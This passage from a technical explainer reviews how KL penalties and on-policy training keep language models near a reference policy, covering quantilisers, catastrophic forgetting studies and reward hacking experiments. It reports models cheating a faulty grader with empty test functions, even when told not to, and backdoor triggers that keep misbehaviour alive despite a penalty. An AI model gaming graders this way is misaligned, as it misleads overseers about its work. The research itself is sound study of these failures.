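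Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. An agent that quantilises ten decisions separately with q = 0.1 could make a particular disastrous sequence 10 billion times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Quantilising the whole sequence once limits the increase to a factor of 10, but requires ranking complete plans.

Researchers also disagree about what a quantiliser would build. According to MIRI, it would avoid handing its decisions to a reward-maximising program if the reference rarely did so. *Embedded Agency* counters that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve quantilisation when it improves itself or creates new agents.

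### Tests on newer models

In recent experiments on language models, a KL penalty failed to reduce reward hacking in one setting and stopped all measured cheating in another. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training Llama-3.1-8B on rewards from a judge model with 14 billion parameters. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all left about as much reward hacking as no penalty, according to a stronger judge. The paper compared penalty weights, not measured divergences, so the result does not show how close the hacking policies were to the original model.

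Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader accepted any test function that the model wrote for itself, even an empty one. They trained with a system prompt that described the model as a programmer, then tested it with that prompt and with others, including one that forbade cheating:

| | Correct (%) | Cheating (%) | Cheating when forbidden (%) |
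| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 38.0 | 0 | 0 |
| No penalty | 45.4 | 49.8 | 53.6 |
| KL penalty | 40.7 | 0 | 0 |
| KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The ordinary penalty, with a weight of 0.05, eliminated the cheating but also most of the gain in accuracy. The last row shows a variant proposed by Zhao and colleagues, which penalises divergence only when the model answers without a system prompt and leaves the model free to change under the training prompt. This variant kept most of the gain, although accuracy varied by several points between runs, and a smaller ordinary penalty might also have kept more of the gain.

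The original model never cheated in these tests, so the policy had to discover the trick by chance during training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their penalty reduces the opportunities to do so. A policy may be able to exploit a judge model without such a discovery, because many slightly different answers can each raise the score a little. This could explain why the same weight of 0.05 failed in the other experiment.

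*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures closeness in the network's parameters instead of its answers. In training on mathematical reasoning, the main directions of the parameter updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions from a clean reference delayed the hacking and better preserved performance on the task.

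Which prompts a designer uses to measure closeness can matter more than the amount of divergence. Zhao and colleagues also taught Qwen3-4B to cheat directly, by supervised training on examples with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without a penalty, it cheated on about 69% of problems under that prompt and under others. When they penalised divergence under the default prompt, it cheated on 11% of problems under the other prompts but 74% under the training prompt. With backdoors, where a trigger in the prompt sets off bad behaviour, the penalty likewise made misbehaviour rarer without the trigger but left it about as common with it.

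## Does closeness need to be an explicit objective?

A policy may stay near its starting point even when the objective doesn't reward closeness. In on-policy training, a model learns from answers it has just produced, so each update mostly shifts probability among answers it already gives. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce fixed answers, however unlikely it was to give them. Either method can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns a new one. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) both found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Both attribute the difference to on-policy training rather than to a KL penalty.

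### Forgetting at equal skill on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model separately on three new tasks, which were mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the only reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL term. In the supervised runs, stronger language models supplied the mathematics and chemistry answers, and another robot model supplied successful demonstrations.

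To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. A model that has learned little has usually forgotten little too, so comparing a single run of each method could mislead. They therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best old-task results at the same level of new-task performance.

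With reinforcement learning, performance on the old tasks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only when performance on the old tasks fell. This drop was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones.

A benchmark score can also drop just because a model formats its answers differently. To check for this, the team compared each model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's. On a scale where 1 means no change, the reinforcement-learning model scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56.

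### A toy task with many correct solutions

Most language tasks have many correct answers, so two policies with the same accuracy can be at very different distances from the original policy. Shenfeld and colleagues reproduced this situation in ParityMNIST, a task small enough to run to completion hundreds of times. The network receives an image of a handwritten digit, and any label with the same parity as the digit counts as correct. For an image of a 4, the correct labels are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

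They first trained the network to recognise pictures of clothing and to do this task, with the task's labels drawn at random from the correct ones. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label, so the network could keep using all five correct labels for each digit.

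Suppose the original, or base, network gives each correct label a probability of 18% and each wrong one 2%. The table compares three policies that are all 99.5% accurate and give every unused label 0.1%:

| Labels used for an even digit | KL(base‖trained), nats | KL(trained‖base), nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five even labels equally | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0 and 4 equally | 2.74 | 0.97 |
| 0 only | 3.73 | 1.65 |

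Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(base‖trained), measured on the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. When they plotted forgetting against it, the runs from reinforcement learning and from both supervised versions lay on a single curve. A quadratic fit gave R² = 0.96 in the toy task and 0.71 in the language models. Other measures did worse in the toy task, with R² of 0.80 for total variation and 0.34 to 0.58 for changes in the network's weights or internal activations.

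A good fit does not prove that divergence causes forgetting, so the researchers also built an oracle dataset. For each picture, they calculated the perfectly accurate label distribution closest to the base network's own and drew labels from it. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also trained a network to copy the outputs of one that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and the copy forgot no more than the original. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on which policy training reaches, not on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning has the advantage of finding a nearby solution without anyone calculating one, which would be impossible for most language tasks.

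### On-policy data or learning from mistakes

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in where the answers come from, but it usually also makes wrong answers less likely. To separate the two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms on the chemistry questions:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's current answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
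| Fixed answers from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE samples answers from the model and trains only on the correct ones. It retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Both on-policy methods reached a given accuracy with much less divergence than the other two. On this one task, then, sampling answers from the model reduced forgetting whether or not training also used incorrect ones.

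Chen and colleagues got a similar result with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested the models on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. The table shows percentage points gained on the trained task and lost on the others for Llama 3.1 8B, where a negative loss is an improvement:

| | Supervised fine-tuning: gain, loss | REINFORCE: gain, loss | GRPO: gain, loss |
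| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |

REINFORCE often learned less, which could by itself reduce forgetting. But GRPO gained more than supervised fine-tuning on two of the tasks and still lost almost nothing elsewhere.

### Why reinforcement learning might find the nearest solution

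Shenfeld and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about rewards of 0 and 1. The model samples answers, and the correct ones follow its own policy π, rescaled to exclude mistakes. Call this rescaled policy π_correct, and let P be the probability that π answers correctly. For any policy q that is always correct,

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π_correct) − log P

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q equals π_correct. The correct samples therefore come from the always-correct policy closest to the current one. The update moves the model towards that policy, and the process repeats. Under the theorem's assumptions, training ends at the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(trained‖base) that the model can represent.

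If the model can represent any policy, this endpoint is the base policy filtered to correct answers. The tilted policy also approaches this filtered policy as β falls to zero, so training without a penalty would act like training with an extremely small one.

Real training may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires the policies to form an exponential family, which neural networks generally do not, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires each update to fit the correct samples so well that the errors across all updates add up to a finite total. Ordinary gradient ascent fails this second condition even in a simple model with one adjustable score per answer. Suppose the base policy gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, a familiar correct answer 40% and an unusual correct answer 10%. Gradient ascent raises the familiar answer's score faster than the unusual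 one's. By the time the policy is 99% accurate, the familiar answer is 30 times as likely as the unusual one, up from 4 times. The policy is still fairly close to the base policy, but its divergence is 0.76 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.64 at that accuracy. Further training would eventually eliminate the unusual answer.

### A less regular relation

Chen and colleagues agree about on-policy data but found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(base‖trained) and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27. This is not a direct replication of the R² of 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, because it measures the fit of a straight line rather than a curve, and Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples.

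In their detailed results for two small models, GRPO always had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. Divergence was a poor guide to forgetting when they compared supervised training on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model with supervised training on correct answers the model itself had produced before training. The version with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six comparisons. The same divergence also doesn't correspond to the same amount of forgetting on different tasks. Llama 1B diverged by 70.6 nats when GRPO taught it the arithmetic puzzle, and lost nothing elsewhere. Qwen 1.5B diverged by only 3.0 nats in supervised training on its own answers to knowledge questions, but lost 14 points.

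Training a model on its own answers worked surprisingly poorly. Those answers are samples from the filtered base policy, so they should be almost as good as the oracle dataset. Yet Llama 1B lost 34.6 points after training on its own answers to knowledge questions, and it moved 39 nats from the base, compared with 4 for GRPO. The filtered policy is close to the base, but training did not converge to it, probably because the model saw at most five fixed answers to each question and learned to reproduce those particular texts.

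Chen and colleagues found that having the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem. The model then matched the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning with little or no more forgetting than GRPO. Training therefore does not have to be fully on-policy, but the answers must come from a reasonably recent version of the model.

Even fully on-policy training can cause forgetting if the new behaviour is far from the old. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Minimising reverse KL, which corresponds to reinforcement learning, moved the second curve to its target and left the first in place, whereas minimising forward KL, which corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, took probability from the old curve. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the target was further away. With only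 one bell curve in the policy, it caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL.

### The direction that predicts forgetting

The usual penalty is KL(trained‖base), but KL(base‖trained) is the better predictor of forgetting. It grows quickly when the trained policy stops doing things that the base policy did, which is close to what forgetting means. If the probability of one answer falls from 10% to 0.01% and the other answers keep their relative proportions, KL(base‖trained) is 0.60 nats, while KL(trained‖base) is only 0.10 nats.

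The theorem also concerns KL(trained‖base), so it does not fully explain the observed relation. This matters little in the toy task, where KL(trained‖base) predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93). At any fixed accuracy, both directions of KL are lowest for the policy that keeps the base's proportions among the correct answers. The two directions can differ more when a penalty has to restrain a network that training is pushing away from that policy.

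### Does adding a penalty reduce forgetting further?

In most of the tests by Chen and colleagues, closeness did not need to be an explicit objective. They ran GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, and found similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests had understated forgetting, because the models might have seen similar material in pretraining. They trained models that process images and text on five recent tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy on each task just after training on it, and average accuracy on all five at the end:

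| | 2B, just after (%) | 2B, at the end (%) | 4B, just after (%) | 4B, at the end (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.5 | 35.3 | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 48.8 | 42.3 | 58.7 | 52.2 |

Reinforcement learning again forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but it still lost about 11 points. The penalty cut that loss to 6.5 points at both model sizes, so Luo and colleagues go too far in concluding that it fails to reduce forgetting. With the penalty, final accuracy was higher for the larger model but lower for the smaller one, because the smaller model learned much less.

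They argue that the penalty is in the wrong place, because GRPO measures divergence on prompts from the current task. A policy could behave exactly as before on those prompts and still change completely on old ones. For the old prompts, they prove that

change in expected reward ≤ B · √( KL(old‖new) / 2 )

where B is the range of possible rewards and the divergence covers whole answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats on old prompts limits the loss to 0.1. No such guarantee holds for divergence on new prompts, so the relation in *RL's Razor* is an empirical regularity that can fail when old and new tasks differ enough.

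Old prompts are often unavailable, so Luo and colleagues instead penalise further movement in the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. For the 4B model, this method averaged 69.7% just after each task and 67.3% at the end. The same algorithm without the penalty fell from 70.1% to 55.9%.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a penalty on the old prompts themselves. It reports training Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat, with a reward model scoring the chat answers. During chat training, the penalties applied only to a stored set of mathematics prompts. Average mathematics scores were:

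| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before chat training | 45.9 | 58.6 | 69.8 |
| No penalty | 4.1 | 35.0 | 56.0 |
| KL(trained‖base) | 34.4 | 41.2 | 23.6 |
| KL(base‖trained) | 35.8 | 52.1 | 62.3 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 52.5 | 62.2 |

Without a penalty, the smallest model lost nearly all its mathematical ability, even though its training was on-policy. This does not contradict the theorem in *RL's Razor*, which covers only rewards of 0 and 1. A reward model gives graded scores, so training keeps moving the policy towards higher-scoring answers instead of choosing among equally good ones.

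KL(base‖trained), the direction that predicts forgetting, also made the better penalty. However, the experimenters tuned the penalty weights only on the 1.7B model, which may explain why KL(trained‖base) did worse than no penalty on the 4B model. Estimating KL(base‖trained) also means training on stored answers from the earlier model, so some of its benefit may come from rehearsing those answers.

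CoKL, the paper's proposed method, penalises only changes in the proportions among correct answers. An ordinary KL penalty also limits accuracy when applied to the same prompts as the reward. If the base policy is right 20% of the time and β = 0.5, the optimum is right only 65% of the time with either direction of KL. CoKL's exact optimum is always correct and keeps the base policy's proportions among correct answers, so it is the same kind of target as the oracle dataset. In the experiment, CoKL preserved about as much mathematics as KL(base‖trained) and scored higher on chat at all three sizes.

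### Consequences for the four views

These results best fit the view that closeness is a temporary aid. If sampling from the current model already keeps a policy near its starting point, developers whose rewards come from reliable checks can drop the penalty with little loss, and several recent recipes do drop it. There is less evidence for the largest models, since none of these reinforcement-learning runs trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

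A designer who values closeness for itself can rely on on-policy training alone only if the starting policy is also the reference policy. Even then it may not be enough, since the Diplomacy agent that started as an imitation of people and trained without a penalty still moved away from human play. If the goal is instead to keep old abilities, the designer should test them directly and penalise divergence on old prompts if they decline.

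On the Bayesian view, the starting policy can act as a prior without appearing in the objective. With rewards of 0 and 1, the policy in the theorem ends up as the base policy conditioned on being correct. But without an explicit closeness term, the designer has no β to set how far to trust the reward, and gradient ascent can distort the relative probabilities that the prior assigns to outputs.

Implicit closeness offers the least protection against a wrong reward. Suppose a faulty grader gives full marks to honest solutions and to cheating, and the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and cheats 3% of the time. The policy nearest to the base model with a perfect score cheats 75% of the time. A KL penalty would keep the same ratio of cheating to honest solutions, but a strong enough one would stop the policy from doing either very often.
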